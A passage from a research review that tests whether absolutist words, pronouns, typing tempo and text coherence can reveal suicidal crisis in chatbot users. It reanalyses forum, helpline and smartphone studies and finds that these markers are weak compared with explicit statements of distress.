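| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 534 | 1.13% | 0.83 |
| Schizophrenia | 591 | 1.14% | 0.86 |
| Eating disorders | 547 | 1.25% | 0.95 |
| Recovery from depression or suicidal ideation | 558 | 1.31% | 0.95 |
| Anxiety | 597 | 1.45% | 0.97 |
| Depression | 529 | 1.45% | 1.00 |
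| Borderline personality disorder | 326 | 1.47% | 1.01 |
| Suicidal ideation | 368 | 1.80% | 1.04 |

The control forums did not differ significantly from one another, even though people on a cancer forum are presumably more frightened than those on a student forum. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone also compared forums for two conditions with strong links to absolutist thinking (borderline personality disorder and eating disorders) with forums for two that have weaker links (post-traumatic stress disorder and schizophrenia). People in both groups used similar amounts of negative emotion words, but those in the first group generally used more absolutist words. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone conclude that absolutist words reflect a style of thinking rather than distress in general.

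This supports the theory behind the marker but makes the marker less useful for detecting acute distress, because someone in crisis after an assault or a cancer diagnosis may use hardly more absolutist words than anyone else.

Explicit content also did better at the hardest comparison, between suicidal-ideation forums and depression forums. LIWC's list of words about death separated the two with a d of 5.28, compared with 1.71 for absolutist words. Absolutist words still differed between groups after the researchers adjusted for negative emotion words, pronouns and LIWC's own list of "certainty" words, but they did not adjust for words about death. The results therefore do not show whether counting absolutist words would improve a detector that already uses explicit content.

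### Why the effect sizes are so large

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report a d of 4.56 between suicidal-ideation forums and control forums, and values above 3.14 between anxiety and depression forums and controls. A d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. If 4.56 applied to individual writers, the two groups would barely overlap, and counting 19 absolutist words would identify almost every suicidal writer.

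The researchers did measure each member separately. But their statistical model groups members by forum, and its tests have about 29 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations behind a result. That is close to the 35 forums in the comparison and far below the 3,867 members. The published values of d fit a standard formula that uses this number:

d = 2t / √df

For suicidal-ideation forums against controls, the test statistic t was 12.43, and 2 × 12.43 / √29 comes to about 4.6.

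Comparing forum averages is a sensible way to test for statistical significance, because members of one forum may pick up each other's habits. But it gives a misleading d, because averages vary much less than individuals do. The four suicidal-ideation forums averaged 92 members each. Individual members had a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points, but the average of 92 such people would have one of only about 0.11, plus any real differences between forums. The gap between the groups is 0.83 points either way, so dividing it by a much smaller spread produces a much larger d.

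The paper's main analysis gives a d of 0.37 for recovery forums against controls, which matches the spread between people. When the researchers repeated the comparison, leaving out one of the seven recovery forums at a time, they reported values from 1.88 to 2.30. Leaving out one forum could not plausibly make the effect at least five times as large every time, so the two sets of figures must be on different scales.

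The paper's averages and standard deviations allow an estimate of d between people. The last three columns below are calculated from them as if the scores followed a bell curve. The real scores were skewed, so these figures are approximate.

| Comparison | Published d | d between people | AUC | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression against control | 3.14 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% |
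| Suicidal ideation against control | 4.56 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 35% |
| Suicidal ideation against depression | 1.71 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 18% |

A d of 0.9 is still a substantial difference for such a simple measure, but it comes from comparing people who chose to post on a suicide forum with people discussing asthma or parenting. The measure does only a little better than guessing at distinguishing people on suicide forums from people on depression forums.

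The forum posts were also much longer than most chat messages. In a 100-word post, a control member would use about one absolutist word and a member of a suicidal-ideation forum nearly two. At the same rates in 15-word chat messages, the control member would use one about every seven messages and the suicidal-ideation forum member one about every four, so most messages from either would contain none.

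*Absolutist Words From Search Volume Data Predict State-Level Suicide Rates* reports that Google searches containing absolutist words were associated with suicide rates in US states between 2004 and 2017. But a state can have more of these searches and more suicides even if the people searching are not the people who die.

### A lasting trait or a passing state

People seem to keep using absolutist words at a raised rate after a crisis is over, so these words may not indicate a crisis. Some depression and suicide forums have recovery sections for members who feel they are currently well. Posts in these sections contained more positive emotion words than those of the control, anxiety, depression or suicidal-ideation groups, but absolutist words still made up 1.31% of the text. The gap between the recovery and control groups was about 70% as large as the gap between the depression and control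 groups.

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone suggest that absolutist thinking may make people vulnerable to depression, or that depression may have a lasting effect on how they write. Either way, a detector would keep flagging people long after they had recovered.

The recovery result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers compared different people and did not follow anyone from illness to health. Encouraging posts may also contain absolutist words, as in "never give up". These words were still much more common in suicidal-ideation forums than in recovery forums. That gap could reflect a temporary rise during a crisis or, more simply, a greater risk of becoming suicidal among people who habitually write in absolutes.

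A study of private messages found no sign of a link between absolutist words and suicidality among psychiatric patients. In the dissertation *Utilization of Linguistic Markers in Differentiation of Internalizing Disorders*, Ivie (2023) analyzed what 112 patients aged 13 to 19 typed on their phones. Thirty had recently attempted suicide, 45 had suicidal thoughts but no attempts, and 37 had no history of either. The three groups used absolutist words at similar rates, and those who had attempted suicide used slightly fewer than the others.

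The sample was too small to rule out a difference as modest as the one between suicidal-ideation and depression forums. But the messages were everyday ones, and clinicians had interviewed the patients who wrote them, so the groups were much better defined than groups of forum members. Patients who had attempted suicide did use more words about death than those with no suicidal history, but the difference was no longer significant once Ivie adjusted for depression.

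### Dutch helpline chats

The chats in the Dutch helpline study by ten Thij and colleagues are closer to chatbot conversations, because people typed short messages and expected a reply. The researchers searched 6.3 million messages from 71,148 chats for 265 words and phrases that cognitive behavioral therapists associate with 12 kinds of distorted thinking. Four Dutch speakers translated the phrases from an English list, and two Dutch experts checked that they still captured the distortions.

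The category for black-and-white thinking is the closest match to the English absolutist words. It includes the Dutch words for "always", "never", "nothing" and "everyone". Help seekers used at least one entry from the category in 13% of their messages, and counselors did so in 7% of theirs. The category also includes *alleen*, which means "alone" as well as "only", so a message that uses it to say the writer feels alone would count as black-and-white thinking.

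Counselors make a convenient comparison group because they were discussing the same subjects as help seekers on the same platform. But they were at work, had training in how to phrase things, and were talking about someone else's life. Phrases in the study's "personalizing" category, which covers taking too much blame, were 20 times as common among help seekers. However, the category includes "because I" and "my fault", which counselors would have little reason to write about themselves, regardless of how they think.

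The researchers therefore also looked at 4,829 Dutch Twitter users and 230 million sentences from Dutch websites. For each group, they measured how often a message, tweet or sentence contained at least one of the 265 phrases.

| Source of text | Share containing a distortion phrase | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Help seekers, average per chat | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| Counselors, average per chat | 13.5% | 7.5 points |
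| Twitter users, average per person | 19.2% | 10.7 points |
| Dutch web sentences | 20.8% | not applicable |

The rate among help seekers was much closer to the rate in ordinary Dutch writing than to the counselors' rate. The counselors' rate is the unusual one, although Ten Thij and colleagues describe the help seekers' rate as "exceptionally high". However, the study counts messages rather than words. If tweets and web sentences were longer than chat messages, they had more chances to contain a phrase, and the true difference between help seekers and ordinary writing would be larger than the study shows.

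The paper's averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.3 for help seekers against Twitter users. The paper's table gives 0.031, which would mean practically no difference, but this appears to be a misplaced decimal point because the same calculation reproduces the table's two other values (0.94 for help seekers against counselors and 0.74 for counselors against Twitter users). A d of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flagged 10% of Twitter users would flag about 20% of help seekers.

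A better comparison group would be people who contacted the same helpline without being suicidal. Ten Thij and colleagues considered building one from the questionnaire that help seekers fill in before a chat, but the answers did not distinguish low from high suicidality well enough. The study therefore shows how people who contact a suicide helpline write, but not whether those at highest risk write differently from the rest.

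### What one message is worth

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users of a chatbot is in acute distress, and that these users write like the Dutch help seekers while everyone else writes like the counselors, an assumption that favors the marker. Black-and-white words appear in 13% of the help seekers' messages and 7% of the counselors', so the likelihood ratio is 13/7, or about 1.9.

If 100 of 100,000 users were in acute distress and each user sent one message, 13 of the distressed users and 6,993 of the other 99,900 would use an absolutist word. A user whose message contains such a word would therefore have a 13 in 7,006 chance of being in acute distress, or about 1.9 in 1,000. That is nearly double the rate among all users but still very low, and a system that relied on these words would miss 87 of the 100 users in distress.

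More realistic comparison groups make the result weaker:

| What the message contains | Comparison group | Likelihood ratio | Chance of acute distress, from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A black-and-white word | Counselors | 1.9 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| Any distortion phrase | Counselors | 1.7 | 1.7 in 1,000 |
| Any distortion phrase | Twitter users | 1.2 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| Any distortion phrase | Web sentences | 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 |

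A chatbot could gather more evidence over many messages, but each message without an absolutist word is slight evidence against a crisis, and most messages contain no such word. A typical help seeker who sent 100 messages would use absolutist words in 13 of them. If every message counted as independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 9, which would raise the chance of acute distress from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100.

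Even that is optimistic, because one person's messages are not independent. Someone who habitually exaggerates will do it throughout the conversation, so a hundred messages will mostly be evidence of that habit.

Absolutist words might still be a weak reason to read a message more carefully, where a false alarm does almost no harm, but they could not justify treating the user differently.

### First-person pronouns

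Researchers have studied "I", "me" and "my" for longer than absolutist words, and the association between these pronouns and depression is well established but small. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people and found an average of 0.13. Pronoun use therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. If the same relationship held between two equal groups, one depressed and one not, the AUC would be about 0.57.

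Pronouns also seem to reflect something broader than depression. In *Depression, Negative Emotionality, and Self-Referential Language*, Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2019) pooled data from 4,754 people in six laboratories and concluded that frequent use of "I" is better understood as a marker of a general tendency to feel distressed. Like absolutist thinking, this tendency is lasting, so it does not show whether someone is in a crisis today.

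Differences can look larger when the groups write about different things. In *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025*, Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025) found that "I" and "me" made up 4.81% of the words of Reddit users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 2.50% of the words of other users. But the other users' most typical words included "wallet" and "cryptocurrency", and people discussing those need to mention themselves less. Ivie compared everyday messages from psychiatric patients with and without suicidal thoughts or attempts and found no significant difference in pronouns. The association may also depend on the language. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports no significant link between these pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean-speaking patients, and notes that Korean speakers often leave out "I".

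### Change within one person

Supporters of the form view can accept all of these figures and still argue that researchers should compare people with their own past writing rather than with other writers. Someone who rarely says "never" and suddenly starts using it may be at risk, even though a person who says it in every conversation may be safe. Comparing people with themselves would remove differences in habit, dialect and education, which account for much of the overlap between groups. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone raised the same possibility but said their data could not test it.

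There is some evidence that absolutist words distinguish people in crisis from other writers. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* (Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by De Choudhury and colleagues in which absolutist language preceded suicidality. De Choudhury's team tried to predict which members of online mental health communities would later use a suicide support forum. Starting to post there is a meaningful change, but it can happen at any point in a long illness and may be a search for help rather than the start of an emergency. Entwistle and colleagues tracked the language of Reddit users with borderline personality disorder in the weeks before and after suicidality. Weekly changes can reveal slow deterioration but would obscure a crisis lasting a few hours.

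The most direct test so far suggests otherwise, at least in the short term. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026) translated the 19-word list into German and gave smartphones to 144 people. A third had clinical depression, a third had milder symptoms and a third had never been depressed. Three times a day for two weeks, participants rated their depressed mood and recorded spoken answers about how they felt and coped.

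The differences between people agreed with the forum study. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the speech of participants with clinical depression and 1.60% of the speech of those who had never been depressed. But when participants with elevated symptoms used more absolutist words than usual, their depressed mood tended to be lower at that moment and higher 12 to 24 hours later.

The momentary link was clearest when the speech was negative in tone, though it was still very weak. An increase of five percentage points in absolutist words would more than triple a typical speaker's rate, but it went with a drop of only about 0.2 points on an 11-point mood scale, which is too small a change for a chatbot to use in either direction.

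The delayed link is more interesting, because a marker that appeared half a day before a person's mood worsened would give time to respond. But Bauer and colleagues measured depressed mood rather than suicidal thoughts, and studied speech rather than typing. They also asked participants to say something that would improve their mood and repeat it twice, so some absolutist words probably came from participants trying to reassure themselves. The delayed result needs replication in people at risk of suicide before anyone relies on it.

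Other studies that follow individuals have mostly found changes in content. In *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* (2025), patients with depression used more positive and fewer negative emotion words when they felt better during sleep deprivation therapy, which can change mood quickly. In *Smartphone-based text obtained via passive sensing*, Ammerman, Kleiman and colleagues (2025) captured the phone screens of 79 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behavior every five seconds of use for 28 days, and asked about suicidal thoughts six times a day. They separated each person's usual level from their changes over time, and found that words about suicide and general risk were associated with reported suicidal thoughts. Their dictionary contained phrases such as "kill myself" and "no point", so the study tested explicit and hopeless content but not absolutist style.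 The screenshots captured what participants read as well as what they wrote.

Personal baselines may not lead to a general rule either. *In their own words* presents case studies of what adolescents typed on their phones before suicide-related hospitalizations, and reports that no topic became reliably more frequent across participants. One participant wrote more about treatment as the hospitalization approached, and another wrote more about school and death. If absolutist words vary in the same way, a system would need to learn each user's warning signs, and most users will never have a recorded crisis for it to learn from.

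#### A study that would settle the matter

A decisive study would combine the word list from the forum research with the methods of Ammerman and colleagues. It would recruit several hundred people with recent suicidal thoughts and, with their consent, record what they typed over several months, including their conversations with chatbots. Participants would answer brief questions about suicidal thoughts and distress several times a day, and more often when either was rising. The researchers would compare what each person wrote in the hours around a crisis with what they wrote when calm, angry or tired, since anger and tiredness could plausibly produce absolutist words too. People in a suicidal crisis may be less likely to answer questions, so the study would also need interviews afterwards to find the episodes the questions missed.

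The number of words each person writes would limit what such a study could detect. Suppose someone types 300 words in an evening and 1% of their words are normally absolutist. They would use three absolutist words on average, but six or more on about 8% of ordinary evenings by chance alone. If a crisis doubled their rate, they would reach six on about 55% of crisis evenings, making the marker more informative than any comparison between groups has suggested. If a crisis raised the rate only from 1.45% to 1.80%, the rates in the depression and suicidal-ideation forums, a threshold of eight words would catch about 18% of crisis evenings and flag 7% of ordinary ones. These figures assume that absolutist words occur at random, but in real writing they are more unevenly distributed because word use changes with the topic.

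The study would also have to compare absolutist words with explicit statements of distress. If people's use of absolutist words doubled only on evenings when they also wrote that they wanted to die, the result would support the theory but would not help a chatbot find anyone it would otherwise miss.

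## Whether typing tempo and fragmented writing indicate crisis

Tempo overlaps less with the meaning of a message than absolutist words do, but the only tempo data a chatbot's server receives are each message's arrival time and length. Anything that happens before the user presses send, including pauses and deleted drafts, stays on the user's device unless software there records it. A web page or app can record keystrokes in its own text box, but researchers who want to study everything a person types on a phone have to replace its keyboard app.

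| Measure | Definition | Where it is available | Ordinary reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-key delay | Time from one key press to the next | User's device | Typing with one hand, a new phone |
| Pause | An unusually long inter-key delay, such as the longest 5% | User's device | An interruption, looking something up |
| Backspace rate | Backspaces as a share of all key presses | User's device | Small keys, poor autocorrect, careful wording |
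| Gap between messages | Time from one message to the next | Server | A long reply to read, other things to do |
| Message length | Number of words or characters | Server | The question that came before, dictation |

Gaps between messages are particularly easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot sends a 300-word reply and the user answers two minutes later. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds to read the reply, which leaves 45 seconds for thinking, typing and any interruptions.

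If a user writes that they want to die, deletes it and sends "ok thanks" instead, the server also receives only the "ok thanks", though the deletion may be the most telling event. Keystroke software would record a burst of typing followed by many backspaces, but someone rewording a complaint to a landlord would produce much the same pattern.

### Typing in people with recent suicidal thoughts

Knol, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Smartphone keyboard dynamics predict affect in suicidal ideation*, studied typing tempo in outpatients who had had suicidal thoughts in the past month. The participants used a research keyboard on their iPhones and answered daily questions about their mood, behavior and suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced 34 of these questions to five underlying patterns, including well-being, anhedonia (a loss of interest and pleasure) and irritability with social conflict.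 They then compared each pattern with eight measures from the phone on the same day, using 1,794 days of data from 55 people.

Slower typing was associated with more anhedonia (p = 0.013) and faster typing with more irritability (p = 0.030). A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if there were none, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. But testing five patterns against eight measures takes 40 tests, so about two would fall below 0.05 by chance. Knol and colleagues therefore multiplied every p-value by 40, which raised the anhedonia result to 0.52 and the irritability result to the maximum of 1. Only the link between less phone movement during typing and more anhedonia remained significant.

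The correction is strict. Before it, six of the 40 tests had p-values below 0.05, three times as many as expected by chance, so some of the links may well be real. But the links are small. Typing one standard deviation slower was associated with only about a tenth of a standard deviation more anhedonia. Pauses and backspaces showed no link with any of the five patterns, even before the correction.

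Data on phone movement would be of little use to most chatbots, because it comes from the phone's motion sensor. The link also disappeared in some reanalyses limited to periods without missing data.

The study could not have detected a change in typing that lasted only as long as a crisis, because the researchers averaged typing over whole days. If someone typed evenly across 15 waking hours and a two-hour crisis slowed their typing by 30%, the day's average would slow by only 4%. None of the five patterns isolated suicidal thinking, and Knol and colleagues write that they do not know how anhedonia, as they measured it, contributes to suicidal thinking.

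Collecting the data was also difficult. The researchers excluded 44 of 104 participants because of missing keyboard data. Some of them disliked the autocorrect, needed to type in another language or had an incompatible phone.

### Contradictory results across studies

*Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* (Ren, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of how people with depressive symptoms use their devices, 14 of which recorded keystrokes. The review sorted the measures into 36 types, from call counts to typing speed, and found that none consistently rose or fell with depressive symptoms. In one study, longer delays between keystrokes were associated with more severe depression, but in another, more distressed people had slightly shorter delays, with a correlation of only 0.07.

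Message timing has received even less attention. The measure most like a gap in a chatbot conversation is the time people take to reply to a text message. Researchers have mostly combined reply time and message length with other measures in predictive models, so there are few results for either alone. The evidence on nighttime phone use is mixed. One study found that people with depression started using their phones earlier after midnight, but findings conflict on whether depression is associated with longer or shorter use at night.

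Three studies in the review combined several keystroke measures and reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.98. These results give the form view some support, since weak signals can be informative together, but the models were built to recognize depression rather than acute distress. The models may also have learned differences in age, phone and typing habits between people with and without depression, rather than signs of depression itself. Ren and colleagues call for tests on independent data.

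*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether typing follows a person's mood through the day. The researchers asked young Dutch speakers about their emotions ten times a day for two weeks. They compared each answer with what the person had typed in the half hour before and after it, which gave 3,929 comparisons from 59 people. Typing measures predicted at most about 1% of the variation in any emotion. After correction for multiple tests, none was significantly linked to anxiety, sadness or stress.

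The few links that remained had correlations between 0.05 and 0.10. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53 to 0.56. People held keys down more briefly when they felt more aroused and typed more characters when they were angry. They also wrote more words when they were stressed, which fits poorly with the idea that short answers are a sign of distress. But the volunteers were mostly calm, averaging 13 for sadness and 27 for stress on a scale from 0 to 100, so the study provides little evidence about changes that appear only in extreme distress.

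Backspacing, a possible sign of agitation or indecision, did not clearly distinguish adults with mood disorders from healthy adults in *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024). Backspaces made up 16.5% of key presses among 101 adults with mood disorders and 14.5% among 27 healthy adults, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers then grouped people by low, medium and high backspace rates. The medium group had more severe depression than the low group, but the high group, which contained only nine people, did not, and had more symptoms of mania instead. People with active suicidal ideation could not take part, so the study cannot show how someone in a suicidal crisis uses the backspace key.

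### How slowing and agitation can cancel out

Depression can slow people's movements and speech, but it can also make them restless. Suppose 100 people normally leave 220 milliseconds between key presses. In a crisis, 50 become agitated and speed up to 190 milliseconds, while the other 50 slow down to 250. The group's average is still 220 milliseconds, although everyone's typing has changed. The two effects could also cancel out within one person, if someone slowed for months by depression becomes acutely agitated and types at their old speed again.

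*Tapping into truth* (Braund, Bal and colleagues, 2025) looked for these effects in 895 Australian students with an average age of about 14. The students copied a passage on their phones as fast as they could for 30 seconds. Those who reported more slowing or restlessness typed no faster or slower than the others. But a single question covered both slowing and restlessness, so students with opposite problems could give the same answer. Copying at full speed also leaves little room for the hesitations of ordinary writing.

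The students made 97 key presses on average. Those who typed with only their right hand made about 14 fewer than those who used both hands, and boys made 13 to 15 fewer than girls. Each additional point on the 0-to-3 question about loss of interest went with only three fewer key presses, or about nine across the whole range, which is less than the difference between typing with the right hand and typing with both.

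A detector could avoid the cancellation by looking for a departure from each person's usual speed in either direction, but it would catch fewer crises than one that checks only the correct direction. Suppose a crisis shifts someone's speed by one standard deviation of their normal variation, and the detector is allowed to flag 10% of ordinary sessions. If crises always sped people up, checking only for faster typing would catch 39% of them, while checking both directions would catch 26%. The detector would also flag people whose speed changed for ordinary reasons, such as switching to typing with one thumb.

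These typing studies all measured depression, mania, daily symptoms or passing emotions. None recorded how people type in a conversation while in acute distress, so the studies weaken the case for treating tempo as a sign of crisis but don't show that typing stays the same during one.

### How software measures fragmentation

Readers can usually recognize fragmented writing, but software has to measure it, usually by calculating coherence, which is how closely each sentence is related to the next.

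The program splits the text into sentences and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These numbers come from patterns in large collections of text. *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis* explains that words that occur in similar contexts, such as "desk" and "table", have similar vectors. Older programs average the vectors of the words in a sentence, while newer ones calculate a vector for the sentence directly.

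Next, the program compares neighboring sentences. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but an invented example needs only two, one for family and one for household matters.

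| Sentence | Family | Household |
|---|---|---|
| My sister called this morning. | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| She wants to visit on Sunday. | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The fridge is making that noise again. | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first two sentences have a similarity of 0.99, and the second and third have a similarity of 0.45, so the text's average coherence is 0.72 and its lowest is 0.45. Similarity drops because the subject changes, although nobody would call these three sentences fragmented.

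In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) moved sentences around in chapters from six classic books, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The more sentences they moved, the lower the text scored on the coherence measure.

A person in crisis may write text that scores very high on coherence. If someone writes "I can't do this" three times in a row, the sentences have identical vectors, so the coherence score is 1, the maximum. The suicide crisis syndrome includes both rumination, which could raise the score, and a flood of thoughts, which could lower it.

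### What the psychosis studies show

Researchers developed coherence measures to study psychosis, in which people can lose touch with reality and their speech can drift from one subject to another. Bedi and colleagues held interviews of about an hour with 34 people aged 14 to 27 who had mild or early psychotic symptoms. Five developed psychosis 3 to 16 months later. They differed from the other 29 in the minimum coherence between neighboring phrases, the length of their longest phrase and their use of words such as "which".

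The paper reports 100% accuracy, compared with 79% for a prediction based on clinical ratings. With so few cases, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a prediction works, because a rule that predicted psychosis for nobody would have been right for 29 of the 34 participants, or 85%.

The 100% accuracy also cannot come from the test the paper describes. The method treats each person's three features as a point in space, draws the smallest solid shape that contains the 29 people who stayed well, and predicts psychosis for anyone outside it. The test was supposed to leave out each person in turn and redraw the shape. Anyone at a corner of the original shape would fall outside the one redrawn without them. A solid shape has at least four corners, so the test should have misclassified at least four of the 29. The reported figure probably describes the shape drawn with all 29 included.

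*Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to another team's interviews with young people at high risk. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, a 2026 review, gives the accuracy as 79%. According to *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia*, the predictive features were lower coherence, more variable coherence and fewer possessive pronouns. Low coherence was therefore predictive in a second group, which is better evidence for it as a marker than the perfect score in the first group.

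These findings don't establish coherence as a marker of suicidal crisis. In psychosis, ideas become less connected, whereas the theory of cognitive constriction holds that a suicidal person's thoughts narrow to a single problem and a single way out. Such narrowed thinking might well produce unusually coherent text. The studies also used long spoken interviews to predict psychosis months ahead, and Bedi and colleagues excluded anyone whose risk of self-harm was too high for outpatient care.

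### Coherence in forum posts and personal writing

*Reduced speech coherence in psychosis-related social media forum posts* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2024) measured coherence in 1.3 million Reddit posts and adjusted the averages for the posts' length and tone. The last column gives Cohen's d for the difference from general forums, such as those for dating advice.

| Forum | Average coherence | d |
|---|---|---|
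| General forums | 0.276 | not applicable |
| Depression | 0.275 | 0.01 |
| Anxiety | 0.272 | 0.04 |
| Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.259 | 0.20 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.258 | 0.21 |
| Autism | 0.255 | 0.25 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.253 | 0.27 |
| Dissociative identity disorder | 0.230 | 0.55 |

Posts on the depression forum were almost exactly as coherent as those on general forums. A detector that flagged low coherence would pick out more autistic users than depressed ones. The study did not include a suicide forum, so the results do not show directly how suicidal people write, but they do not support the idea that emotional pain in general makes writing fragmented.

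Sentence length also affects the coherence score. Sentences that were ten words longer went with an increase of about 0.02, roughly the difference between the depression and schizophrenia forums. People who chat in short sentences would therefore tend to score lower. A one-sentence message has no neighboring sentences to compare, and the researchers excluded such posts. A program could compare consecutive messages instead, but a user may have changed the subject to answer the chatbot's question.

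Coherence did little better in writing about painful experiences. In *Multi-Level Narrative Evaluation Outperforms Lexical Features for Mental Health*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2026) analyzed 830 Chinese texts, each written over 20 to 30 minutes about an emotionally significant event. They tested how well different features predicted the severity of each writer's symptoms.

| Features | AUC, depression | AUC, anxiety | AUC, trauma |
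|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence coherence | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Word counts | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Language model's ratings of the whole story | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Age and gender | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the organization of a story matters more than its vocabulary. The language model's ratings predicted trauma clearly better than age and gender did, but their advantage for depression and anxiety was tiny. The ratings also measured content as well as form. The most influential one was for biased thinking, and another was for the distress that writers reported, so the model was partly scoring what they said about themselves.

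None of these studies measured coherence in crisis chats. The Israeli and Dutch helpline studies searched for words and phrases instead. Whether fragmentation distinguishes people in crisis from other people who type in short bursts therefore remains untested.

### Innocent reasons for broken or hurried writing

Many people split one thought across several messages, leave out punctuation and abandon a sentence once the meaning is clear. Most programs would classify "wait", "no the other one" and "nvm found it" as fragmented. On a phone, autocorrect can replace a word with nonsense, and a user who expects the chatbot to understand may not bother to fix it. Dictation can produce long, unpunctuated text without any keystrokes.

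People who are not in crisis may also type quickly or in fragments. Someone in a hurry for directions at a station may type fast, make mistakes and send three messages in ten seconds. A parent may stop mid-sentence to deal with a child and return half an hour later. People writing in a second language may pause to find a word or leave a sentence incomplete.

Comparing users with their own past writing would not rule out temporary causes such as haste. The same person types differently at a desk and on a bus, and a chatbot with only timing data cannot distinguish distress from a poor connection.

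### Distress that people write calmly

A detector that looks for frantic or broken writing will miss people who describe their distress in an orderly way. Someone may write three polite, well-punctuated paragraphs about a debt, a separation and a prescription. Their typing tempo and coherence would not indicate distress, though the content might worry a careful reader by the second paragraph.

*Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives* (Kim, 2026) does not establish that such restraint is common, although it appears to. Its author, Ryan SangBaek Kim, says in *A new study mapped 350,000 relationship stories* (Dolan, 2026) that people often described painful experiences in "calm, restrained, or indirect language".

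Kim scored each post separately for the complexity of its story and the intensity of its emotional language. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.009. About 8% of the posts combined a high emotion score with little narrative structure. Kim uses the labels "strategic understatement" and "collapse", which suggest restrained and fragmented distress.

The problem lies in the emotion score. Kim's article about the dataset, *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)* (2026), gives the formula:

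score = 5 × (compound + 1)

"Compound" is the output of a word-based program that rates text from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. On the 0-to-10 emotion scale, neutral language therefore scores 5 and very positive language 10, while very negative language scores 0 and counts as low in emotion. Posts in the "understatement" and "collapse" groups averaged more than 9.9, so their wording was extremely positive. A short post calling a boyfriend the kindest man alive would fit these groups much better than a restrained account of despair.

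*Robust to Which Measure?* (Kim, 2026) describes a later analysis of the same posts using measures of emotional strength. The correlation with complexity was −0.061 when positive and negative sentences could cancel each other out, and 0.186 or 0.220 when they could not. More complex stories contained slightly stronger emotional language on two of the three measures. No version of the analysis could compare the posts with how the writers felt, because nobody had asked them, and Kim acknowledges that the scores do not measure subjective emotion.

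Studies that did ask people about their feelings are more informative. *The interplay between momentary experienced and verbally expressed negative affect within interactions* reports inconsistent evidence that people used more negative language when they felt worse. In the study by Carlier and colleagues, neither sadness nor anxiety was significantly linked to any category of words participants typed, including words about sadness. But when participants recorded spoken answers about what they had been doing and how it made them feel, they used more sad and negative words when they felt sadder than usual. Speech differs from typing in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the stated-intent view that people reveal more when someone asks.

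Restrained writing may also reflect a lasting trait. People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their emotions. According to *Alexithymia in the Narratization of Romantic Relationships*, people with high alexithymia used fewer words in stories about their relationships, and their emotion words were mostly negative. A short, flat message from such a person may be how they normally write, whether or not they are in crisis.

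### Data that would answer the question

Helplines could answer part of this question with records they may already have. A chat service that stores the time of every message could compare chats that counselors judged to show imminent risk with other chats about suicide. Researchers would measure how the length of each person's messages and the gaps between them changed during the chat, adjusting for the length of the counselor's last message. They would then add these changes to a model that already uses explicit content and test whether its predictions improved. Because counselors may themselves treat long silences as a sign of danger, the study would also need a label that did not depend on their judgment, such as the person's own answers to questions about their intent.

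Studying inter-key delays would require new data. A study that followed individuals for months, like the one suggested for absolutist words, could collect this data through a chat program that recorded keystrokes in its own text box. Its surveys would ask about slowing and agitation separately, as well as which device and hand people were using and whether they were in a hurry. Researchers could then compare a person's typing during a crisis with their typing in an ordinary rushed conversation on the same phone.

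A study of fragmentation would first need to check that software measures what people recognize as fragmented writing. Clinicians could rate how broken the writing was in a sample of helpline chats without knowing the risk labels, and researchers could test whether coherence scores matched those ratings. A mismatch would make any difference in coherence between crisis chats and others hard to interpret. If the scores and ratings agreed, researchers could compare chats with similar message lengths and topics, and include angry, joking, hurried and calm conversations with ordinary chatbots.

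## Whether talk of having no way out signals immediate danger

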